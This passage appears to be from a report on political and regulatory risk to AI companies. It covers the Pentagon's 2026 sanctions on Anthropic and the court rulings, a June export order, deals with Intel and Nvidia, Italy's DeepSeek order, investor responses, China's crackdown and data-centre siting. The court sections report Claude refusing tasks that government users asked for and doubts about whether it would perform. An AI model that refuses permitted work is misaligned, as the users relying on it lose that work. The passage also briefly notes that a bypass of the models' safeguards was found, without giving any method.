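Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards against mistakes. The law requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures the department considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress left this out. The department's own regulations require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

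To decide whether the government had retaliated, Lin had to ask whether it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. The government argued that it would have, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty and was sanctioned only after it turned down the contract. Lin pointed out that the memo lists the company's conduct in the press among its reasons and that the sanctions came one day after Amodei's public refusal. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also counted against the government, because it implied that Claude was essential to national security. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a buyer can badly want a product and still distrust its seller. But it is hard to see why officials who truly feared sabotage would consider forcing Anthropic to keep supplying them.

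In the ruling, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, similarly argues that the government can stop buying at any time but must use the procurement system Congress built. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

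### The appeals court ruling

Anthropic had less success in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

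On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. The two judges concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would perform as needed.

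The government's best argument is that an army that plans around a tool needs to know it will work. This doesn't depend on any suspicion of sabotage, because a refusal in the middle of an operation does the same damage whatever the supplier's motives. The evidence for the argument is mixed. Lin's order describes one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the sanctions that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in the operation.

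The legal question was whether such openly declared limits count as a supply-chain risk. Section 4713 is broader than section 3252, covering the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that Katsas and Rao read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully arranging or controlling something. On that reading, a supplier's motive is irrelevant.

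Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate" describe hostile and deceptive acts and that Congress passed the law to stop people who commit them. Under the majority's definition, Henderson wrote, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" its product.

Henderson's objection matters well beyond Anthropic, because software companies routinely restrict how customers may use their products. The majority's view of AI as inherently unpredictable could affect even more companies. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other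 AI model. If opacity is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI supplier, and it would be choosing which ones to exclude on other grounds.

### Why both rulings can stand

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Lin decided that Anthropic was not an adversary planning sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon didn't need to show that it was. The California trial court is not bound by the D.C. Circuit, and neither court had power over the other's case. The government itself relied on this separation in September, when it told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

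The two courts disagreed about the Constitution. On free speech, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its support of AI regulation, while Lin found that speech was a main reason. They differed partly because they examined different acts. Lin was also judging the two posts, in which Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance, and a ban on commercial dealings that went far beyond refusing to buy from the company. But the designation letters came from the same decision in the same week, so officials are unlikely to have had one motive under section 3252 and another under section 4713.

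The courts also disagreed on fair procedure. Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard its answer before acting, because nothing justified the rush. Section 4713 allows an agency to delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and the D.C. Circuit found prompt notice afterwards and a fair chance to respond sufficient. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic reported that it received the Pentagon's decision on 4 June, three months after the designation, in response to its request for reconsideration.

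Lin relied on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had made on 18 August. In that case Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, won the right to see the unclassified evidence and reply before the Pentagon labelled it a Chinese military company. Five weeks later, an American supplier received less protection from the same court than Hesai had, because the Pentagon had claimed urgency under a statute that allows for it.

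Taken together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the government-wide ban and the ban on commercial dealings are unlawful unless a higher court reverses Lin. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it loses far less than it would have under the measures Hegseth announced. Michael said in early September that the Pentagon still regarded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

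On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court had not yet decided, and predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse bases this prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive.

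### The export order of June 2026

The government acted against Anthropic again on 12 June, while the designation was still before the courts. It ordered that a licence be required before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The order could apply to people inside the United States because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export (a "deemed export").

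The order came in what exporters call an "is informed" letter. American export regulations allow the Commerce Department to use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on a single firm without publishing a rule or inviting comment. The government had used one in April 2025 to require a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

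Export law is harder to apply to the use of an AI model than to a chip. A customer who types a question into Claude receives an answer but never the model itself. Older Commerce Department guidance treated providing computing power over the internet as a service, not an export. A company could have argued that the same reasoning covers a chatbot, but it would have struggled to get a judge to rule quickly because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review.

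The order reportedly followed the discovery of a way to bypass the models' safeguards against dangerous requests. Such a flaw can justify acting quickly and in secret. Taking a model offline is also easy to reverse, unlike seizing a factory. If David Sacks's account is right, the order was a last resort, because Anthropic had already declined to fix or withdraw the model.

Anthropic objected to the order's lack of detail and severe standard. The order also suited the problem poorly, because an American can exploit a faulty safeguard as easily as a foreigner can, and most foreign users had no intention of attacking anyone. Officials most likely used export control because Congress had passed no general statute for ordering an unsafe AI model offline, and export control is one of the few powers that take effect immediately and without a hearing.

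The order restricted access by nationality, but online services usually know a customer's email address and payment card, not their citizenship. Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners overnight, so it turned the models off for everyone worldwide. After a partial release, the government withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. The direct loss was at most about 5% of a year's sales of the two models, assuming customers came back. The order ended before a court could rule on whether it was valid, so that question remains open. Developers planning a release now know that they could receive a similar order, but not when.

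The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model, which suggests it was concerned about powerful models in general and not only about Anthropic. A company that agrees to such a request loses the same sales as one that receives a formal order, but it has no order to challenge in court.

### Bargains with Intel and Nvidia

Some government actions aimed at a single firm are investments rather than punishments. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. It funded the purchase with money it had already awarded to Intel: $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to subsidise chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China.

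The deal gave Intel cash sooner and cancelled the government's right to reclaim or share profits from $2.2 billion in earlier grants. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. It also had a public reason for the deal, since Intel is the only American company that makes the most advanced kinds of chips in the United States. But Intel had planned its factories around grants and ended up having to give up shares to get the money, a mild example of Vernon's obsolescing bargain. Other companies with CHIPS Act awards had to consider whether the government would ask them for shares too.

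In August 2025 Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected the payment but had published no regulation requiring it. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The companies had little reason to sue, since keeping 85% of the revenue was better than making no sales, and outsiders would struggle to show a court that the arrangement had harmed them.

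In December Trump announced a similar arrangement for a more powerful chip, the H200, with a 25% share. The next month the government imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips, exempting those destined for American data centres. Chips made in Taiwan can pass through the United States on their way to China, so a tariff can collect roughly the same money under a published rule. The rate was higher than in August, but companies could now look it up, so the policy had become stricter and less arbitrary as this report defines those terms.

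### How Italy treated DeepSeek

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority took action similar to the June order. Its target was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had just become famous for a cheap and capable chatbot. On 28 January the authority gave the company 20 days to explain what personal data it collected, where it stored them and on what legal basis. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority called this reply completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

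The order was fast and named one firm, and the Italian authority could be as blunt as the American government. But the order was easier to foresee, because the European Union's data protection law had applied since 2018 to any company offering services to people in Europe, and the same authority had used it against OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023. Access to ChatGPT was restored about a month later, after OpenAI made changes. A foreign company's lawyers can warn it beforehand about the risk of ignoring a well-known law. DeepSeek could also have gone to an ordinary court.

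### The acts against the four tests

The table applies the tests of notice, stated reasons, generality and court review to each act.

| Act | Notice | Stated reasons | Generality | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, February 2026 | Three-day ultimatum, no hearing | Accusations, no security evidence | One firm | Strong: judge suspended both in 27 days |
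| Section 3252 designation, March 2026 | None on the findings | Short memo, which Anthropic saw only after suing | One firm | Strong: same judge, same day |
| Section 4713 designation, March 2026 | After the fact | Given, and sufficient for the D.C. Circuit | One firm | Available but slow: ruling after 205 days |
| Export order, June 2026 | Disputed | No specifics in the letter | One firm, with a request to another | Very limited |
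| Intel stake, August 2025 | Negotiated | Public, but general | One firm | Little in practice |
| Nvidia and AMD revenue share, August 2025 | Negotiated, no published rule | Price of a licence | Two firms | Little in practice |
| Italian order against DeepSeek, January 2025 | Two days after first questions | Published | One firm, under a general law | Ordinary courts |

The generality column is the least useful if read alone, because almost any enforcement action names somebody. The important question is whether the firm could have found the rule beforehand and worked out that it was breaking it. DeepSeek could have done both. Anthropic could see the "any lawful use" rule in January, but it could not have learned from any published rule that suppliers who refused it would lose their other customers. The June order had no public standard against which a developer could have tested its model.

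Anthropic's own record slightly weakens its complaint about February, because it shows that Hegseth told the company on 24 February almost exactly what he would do, including cutting it off from other agencies. Anthropic had no warning of the finding that it might sabotage its own product, however, and no chance to rebut it. The Pentagon could easily have met most of the objections by sending Michael's memo to the company and waiting two weeks for a reply. It had used Claude for two years and gave itself six months to remove it, so it would have been hard to argue that a two-week delay was dangerous.

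The strongest protection in these cases was a judge's power to suspend a government action while the case continued. Lin's injunction came within a month and preserved most of Anthropic's federal business for the five months before a final ruling. Under section 4713 the company had the same right to sue, but without a suspension it stayed excluded for all 205 days. In June, even a quick ruling might have come too late to help. Investors comparing countries therefore have reason to consider how quickly a court can stop an official, as well as whether it can.

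The two harshest American actions of 2026 both hit Anthropic, and OpenAI gained from the first, announcing its own agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. An industry-wide hazard rate would miss this difference between firms. Anthropic was exposed partly because of its public positions and partly because officials considered its models powerful enough to worry about. Of these, a competitor could easily avoid only the public positions.

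## How investors responded

Anthropic kept its public positions through the disputes of 2026, and investors paid a higher price at each share sale that followed. Its revenue was growing several-fold in the same months, so it is hard to tell how the disputes affected the price. The effects of China's campaign against its internet companies from 2020 to 2022 are easier to judge, because those companies had daily share prices and more time has passed.

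### Anthropic's fundraising and listing

On 12 February 2026, two weeks before President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to its announcement, *Anthropic raises $30 billion in Series G funding* (2026). On 28 May, with one of the Pentagon's two designations still in force, the company raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, as it announced in *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* (2026). Cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of that, so only about $50 billion came from new decisions to invest.

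In November Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had first planned to sell 825 million at $70 to $78, and that some investors were worried about tougher regulation under a Democratic Congress. The shares closed their first day, 19 November, at $97.17, for a market value of about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

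The table compares each valuation with annualised revenue. The February and May figures are the company's own. The November figure is four times the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz (2026) gives in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
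| 28 May | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| 18 November (offer price) | $81 billion | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | 22 |
| 19 November (first close) | – | $1.75 trillion | $67 billion | 26 |

Between February and May, the period of the Pentagon dispute, the ratio fell by about a quarter. Investors may have been discounting for political risk, or they may equally have doubted that a company whose sales had more than tripled in three months could keep up that pace. The ratio hardly moved between May and the November offer, a period that includes the June export order.

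Foreign investors did not visibly retreat. GIC and Temasek, which invest for the Singaporean state, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, took part in Anthropic's private rounds in both February and May. The Qatar Investment Authority, JPMorganChase and the American venture firm Founders Fund appear only on the February list. Anthropic named just the larger participants in each round, so their absence in May doesn't show that they sold shares or refused to buy.

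Anthropic's share price has swung widely since the listing. It reached $114.99 on the first day (CBS News) and fell to about $86 on the second (Nolan, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*, 2026). On 24 November it fell below $76, for reasons that were not clear at the time (Inquisitr, *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*, 2026). Scott (*Anthropic (NASDAQ: ANT) Stock's 49% Rebound*, 2026) gives a low of $73.85 and a recovery to about $110 by 1 December. That recovery added about $650 billion to the company's market value in about a week, based on roughly 18 billion shares.

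### What the prospectus told buyers

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares, on 26 October. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Much of the section is routine, but the political warnings deserve more weight than the rest because they mostly describe things that had already happened.

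Anthropic told investors that it might be investigated, or that officials might enforce rules against it but not against similar rivals. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes the phrase "disproportionately or selectively targeted". Stanciuc adds that the company saw a risk of worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic also listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of export controls, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. It expected to keep speaking about AI policy and backing political groups, so investors could not assume that it would reduce the risk by keeping quiet.

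Anthropic warned of "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the Pentagon dispute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on an earlier version of the prospectus. The company expected harm to its reputation even if it won in court. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

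Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that Anthropic may still have left out a more specific danger, which is that the government might get control of the company for much less than its target valuation. The US constitution lets the government take private property, including company shares, if it pays "just compensation".

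The amount of compensation matters to investors as much as the chance of seizure. If they expect to be paid the full market price, they stand to lose only whatever they thought the company was worth above that price. But the government can lower the market price by threatening the company first, so a rule that pays market value protects shareholders well only if the court ignores the effect of the threats on the price.

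Shareholders also face proposals from the other side of American politics. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Such a law would be far stricter than anything the government did to Anthropic in 2026, but less arbitrary. Unlike the June export order, it would apply to several companies and need a vote in Congress, which would give investors months to respond.

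### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year in May. If all sales had stopped for the 18 days of the June order, the company would have lost 47 × 18/365, or about $2.3 billion. This is an upper bound on the direct loss at that rate of sales, because Anthropic switched off only its two newest models. The rate had probably risen by June. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts it above $65 billion in July, which would raise the bound to $3.2 billion, or a third of 1% of the May valuation.

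Customers who left for good could cost Anthropic far more. Its revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, blames less popular models, strong competition from OpenAI and complaints about how long Anthropic kept users' data. Some customers may also have left because they feared another shutdown, but it's impossible to tell how many from total revenue. Anthropic estimated its losses at several billion dollars, but that figure is weak evidence because the company gave it in court during the designation dispute, when it was seeking an urgent order and had a strong incentive to estimate high.

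### Why a rising valuation is weak evidence

Growth can hide a large political discount. If a company's income C grows at a steady rate g, the earlier formula for its value becomes C/(r + h − g). Suppose investors require a return of 10%, expect growth of 4% and see no political hazard. The company is then worth 16.7 times its yearly income. If they come to expect growth of 7% and a political hazard of 2%, it is worth 20 times its income, a fifth more than before. Without the hazard it would be worth 33 times its income, so political risk has removed 40% of its value even though its price has risen.

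Expectations for Anthropic vary enough to hide an effect of this size. Before the listing, an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge* considered a price of about 31 times July's annualised revenue. To justify that price, Anthropic would have to raise its margins from an estimated 44% to 70%, keep its users, and avoid spending all its cash on computing for the next model. A small change in any of these assumptions would move the price more than a modest political discount would.

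Anthropic also has no good comparison company. OpenAI is the closest, and investors valued it at $852 billion in March, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI won Pentagon work when Anthropic lost it, so comparing the two would exaggerate the harm from the designation. The comparison would also understate the harm from the export order, because the government asked OpenAI to limit its own model in June.

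Some buyers may have expected the government to retreat. Four days after the June order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum predicted a settlement within 48 hours and another confrontation six weeks later (interviewed in Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). If a confrontation stopped all sales for two days every six weeks, the company would lose about 5% of its revenue, so an investor who expected that pattern could still pay nearly full price. The order actually lasted 18 days, and the price investors paid in November partly reflects the fact that it had ended.

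Economists usually deal with these problems by using an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return they would expect given how the rest of the market moved. The method requires a price that changes daily, news that surprised investors, no other important news at the same time, and an effect larger than the share's usual movements. Anthropic's shares were not trading in February or June, so an event study can't measure how its own share price reacted to either act.

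The substitutes for a share price are poor. Amazon raised the book value of its Anthropic stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter, when most of the shutdown took place, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The increase most likely reflects the May fundraising, since companies normally revalue private holdings when somebody buys shares in them. Amazon's own share price is also a poor guide, because its stake in Anthropic is a small part of a very large company. By October, prediction markets let people bet on Anthropic's value, and Mowshowitz calculates from them that it fell about 4% when the third-quarter revenue became public. If those markets were active in September, the same method could estimate how the appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon affected Anthropic's value, though a few bettors can move a small market.

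Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so the full appeals court's decision on whether to rehear the case could be the first act whose effect on investors can be properly tested. But if the shares normally move about 6% a day, which is less than they did on several days in November, only a rise or fall of more than about 12% would stand out. At the offer price, a 12% move is $180 billion, nearly 80 times the upper bound on revenue lost in June.

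### China's internet crackdown

China's campaign began with Ant Group, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate. On 3 November 2020 the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, which would have raised about $35 billion two days later. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech ten days before the suspension. The regulators also had a serious concern, because Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan ($250 billion) of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, leaving banks to bear nearly all the losses if borrowers stopped paying.

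In December 2020 China's market regulator opened an antitrust case against Alibaba for pressing merchants to sell only on its platforms. The following April it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China. In July 2021 the internet regulator began a data-security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York, and then ordered app stores to remove its main app. Later that month the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects to reduce the cost to families and the pressure on pupils. It also limited how long children could play online games and stopped approving new games for eight months.

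These companies already had listed shares, so a rough event study is possible. The table shows the change in a Chinese company's New York shares minus the same day's change in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

| Day | News | Share | Change | S&P 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2020 | Exchange suspends Ant's listing | Alibaba | −8.1% | +1.8% | −9.9 |
| 24 December 2020 | Antitrust case opens | Alibaba | −13.3% | +0.4% | −13.7 |
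| 12 April 2021 | First trading after the record fine | Alibaba | +9.3% | 0.0% | +9.3 |
| 23 July 2021 | Reports of the tutoring ban | TAL Education | −70.8% | +1.0% | −71.8 |
| 16 March 2022 | Officials promise to finish the campaign soon and support markets | Alibaba | +36.8% | +2.2% | +34.6 |

The S&P 500 is a crude benchmark for Chinese companies, but most of the differences are too large to be ordinary noise. Alibaba's shares rose after the largest antitrust fine in Chinese history, presumably because many investors had feared worse and the fine ended the case. The penalty was strict, but it rested on a published law and a stated percentage of sales, so investors could calculate its cost. In December, when nobody knew how the case would end, they had cut Alibaba's market value by far more than the eventual fine.

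The March 2022 jump is an imperfect measure of how much of the low price came from uncertainty about what officials would do next, because they also promised to stabilise the property market and cooperate with American regulators over listings.

Alibaba's shares fell 80%, from $317 in late October 2020 to about $63 two years later. Ant was worth about $315 billion at its planned listing price, but it bought back shares in 2023 at a valuation below $80 billion.

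Other events lowered prices too. In December 2020 a new American law threatened to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges if American inspectors could not check their audits. When the US securities regulator named the first five companies at risk in March 2022, an index of US-listed Chinese shares fell 10% in a day. But Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, has its main listing in Hong Kong and also lost more than 70% of its value between early 2021 and late 2022, so delisting rules can't have been the main cause of its fall. The pandemic at first helped online companies, and Alibaba had already lost more than 60% of its value by the time of the long Shanghai lockdown in spring 2022.

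The ten months to the end of August 2021 are the best period for judging the crackdown's effect on investors. They came before the property slump became acute in September 2021, when the developer Evergrande struggled to pay its debts, and before American interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Alibaba's shares fell 47% over those ten months, while the S&P 500 rose by about a third. The growth of rival shopping platforms and early fears about delisting also contributed to Alibaba's fall, so the crackdown explains much of it but not all.

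Venture capital investment in young private companies in China, by contrast, rose from about $87 billion in 2020 to a record $131 billion in 2021, in the middle of the campaign, according to the data company Preqin. Much of it went into chips, robotics and biotechnology, which the government favoured, and less went into consumer internet companies.

Foreign investors pulled back later and much further. In August 2021 the Japanese group SoftBank, a large shareholder in both Alibaba and Didi, said it would hold off on new Chinese investments until the rules became clearer, a textbook case of the option to wait. Venture investment in China by American investors fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook, another data company. The crackdown was only one reason for the fall. The lockdowns, worsening relations between the two governments and the difficulty of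 listing Chinese companies in New York also discouraged investment.

The figures on new companies are the most dramatic but the least reliable. The Financial Times reported in 2024, using data from the Chinese start-up database IT Juzi, that 51,302 companies were founded in 2018 and 1,202 in 2023. The database misses many companies until they raise money or attract attention, so it undercounts recent years. The fall also began before Ant's listing failed, partly because China tightened its rules on investment funds in 2018. Venture-backed founding probably fell sharply, but 98% is not a credible estimate of the crackdown's effect.

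Alibaba's shares stayed below their pre-campaign price for years after investors could see that the campaign had eased. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant about 7 billion yuan and signalled that the campaign was over, and in February 2025 President Xi Jinping met a group of business leaders that included Ma. By October 2025 the shares had risen to about $190, three times their low but still 40% below their 2020 peak. Much of the rise followed Alibaba's success in AI, in which it had promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan over three years.

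### When investors reprice and when they leave

A shareholder who wants to sell must find a buyer, so the first response to political risk is a lower share price. A lower price does not necessarily reduce investment. If Anthropic had sold its shares at $75 in November instead of $83, it would have raised about $8 billion less, and its shares would have been worth about $145 billion less in total. Founders, staff and early investors would have taken nearly all the loss, and the company could still have paid for most of what it planned to build.

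Investors stop putting in new money when a lower price can't make up for the risk. Venture investors depend on a few very large successes to cover many failures, so a government that acts mainly against the most successful companies takes away the returns they rely on. They also need a way to sell, usually a stock-market listing, and from 2021 the Chinese and American governments both made that harder for investors in Chinese companies. Foreign funds could invest in American or Indian companies instead. Chinese investors had fewer alternatives abroad, and many moved to industries the state wanted to support.

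American dominance in AI weakens both responses. High expected returns compensate investors for much of the risk, and an investor still worried about Anthropic can buy shares in Google, or in OpenAI when it lists. No other country except China has a comparable group of frontier developers, and China carries political risks of its own. An act against a single American company therefore tends to move capital between American companies, much as the 2021 crackdown moved Chinese venture money between industries. An arbitrary act against all of them would be a harder test of whether capital stays in the United States, because investors could no longer avoid the risk by switching companies.

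The weak response also removes a restraint on the government. In Thomas and Worrall's model, a government honours its deals because it fears losing future investment. American officials closed Anthropic's newest models in June, and investors gave the company a record sum in November, so officials have little evidence that another such order would cost the country any capital.

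## Data centres and the politics of siting

An AI company's share price can recover from a political shock in a week, but a data centre stays where it is built for decades. Decisions about new sites are therefore better evidence of how much companies fear a government than share prices are, though this evidence takes longer to appear.

### How a company chooses a site

A company choosing a site starts with how much power it needs and by when. The largest projects now need a gigawatt or more, the output of a typical nuclear power plant, and few grids have that much to spare. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list reported waits for a grid connection of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and Northern Virginia, and more than two in Queensland. Many developers avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines, which can let them open a year or more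 sooner. But GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028.

How soon a site can get electricity matters more than the price, because electricity generally comes to less than 10% of an American AI data centre's yearly revenue. The price of land matters even less, at about 1% of the cost of building. Permission to use the land is harder to get than the land itself, so developers often apply at several sites at once or buy approved land from firms that specialise in obtaining permits. A single refusal then does the AI company little harm, though it may ruin the specialist firm.

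Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the cost of building a data centre, and it sells for similar prices everywhere. Cheap labour therefore gives a country little advantage. It matters more whether the US government will license exports of the best chips to that country.

Next the company considers where its customers are. A signal in optical fibre takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back, so a user in Frankfurt waits roughly a tenth of a second longer for a reply from Texas than for one from a nearby data centre. The delay is noticeable in a spoken conversation but not in a written answer that takes several seconds to appear. Data rules are a stronger reason to build nearby, because some hospitals, banks and government agencies have to keep their records inside the country.

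Tax and physical security come late in the calculation unless they are extreme. By then, the calculation already includes most political risk through other variables, such as a later opening date where the council is hostile or a higher insurance premium where there is a war nearby. Only the chance of a sudden closure needs its own term, the hazard rate.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, adding up its costs and income over twelve years and its value at the end. In the model, an American site opens 24 months after approval and is worth about $10 billion, while a German one takes 42 months to open. Opening the American site 18 months late reduces its value by $877 million, more than the combined loss if the state withdrew its tax incentives ($338 million) and the price of electricity doubled ($441 million).

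The United Arab Emirates is the only country that beats the United States in the model. A data centre there opens after 22 months and is worth 3.5% more than one in the United States. The table compares that lead with some political events.

| Site | Value compared with the standard US site |
|---|---|
| UAE, at peace | +3.5% |
| UAE, short war | −1.7% |
| US, without state tax incentives | about −3.4% |
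| US, opening a year late | about −5.5% |
| UAE, prolonged war | −7.8% |
| US, opening 18 months late | about −8.8% |

The estimates for other countries are rougher than the American ones. The figure for the Indian grid, for example, relies mainly on two projects. The model also counts time only from when a project has its main permits, so it leaves out the stage at which local opposition has the most effect.

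The model has no hazard rate either, but one of its results can be used to add one. A 5% rise in revenue increases a site's value by about 8.5%, so losing 1% of revenue every year lowers the value by about 1.7%. A year's delay is as bad as losing about 3.2% of revenue for good, or closing for twelve days every year. If a government closed a site for 18 days, the length of the June 2026 export order, the site would lose about 8.4% of its value if this happened every year and 0.8% if it happened once a decade. For a company that expects such closures to be rare, getting a grid connection six months sooner matters more than avoiding them, since it is worth about 3.5%.

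### Training sites and sites that answer users

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, working as one machine for weeks or months. The site can be far from any customer, so the company looks for the most power in one place at the earliest date. If the site closes, the training run stops. Engineers save copies of the unfinished model and can resume elsewhere if they have a cluster of similar size, but few companies have a spare one.

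Inference, the work of answering users' requests, is easier to divide among sites. Each request needs only a small group of chips, and if one site closes, a company can send requests to another, provided it has spare capacity there and the customer's data may leave the country. Companies tend to choose inference sites based on customers' locations and data law, even where power takes longer to get or costs more. The Carnegie model does not capture this because it assumes that revenue is the same in every country.

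Ordinary data centres have always been built near customers, which is probably why they are spread more widely than AI chips. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* puts the United States' share of large cloud and rented data centre capacity in 2025 at 36 of 83 gigawatts worldwide. That is 43%, compared with its 72% share of AI compute. If inference grows faster than training, AI compute might spread out in the same way, even if political risk played no part. A rising foreign share would therefore be poor evidence that companies were moving for political reasons, unless training sites moved too.

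### Local opposition in the United States

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B, a news organisation that covers Black communities, reported only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota.

Forty-one measures is a small number in a country with about 3,100 counties and more than 19,000 towns and cities, and some restricted building without banning it. The results matter more as a warning to officials elsewhere. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that anger over data centres and electricity prices helped elect a wave of Democrats who had promised to restrain the industry.

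Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. The total does not separate cancelled projects from delayed ones, and it counts each project's full planned cost, which developers often exaggerate. Even so, the figure shows that opposition was a serious obstacle well before the 2026 elections.

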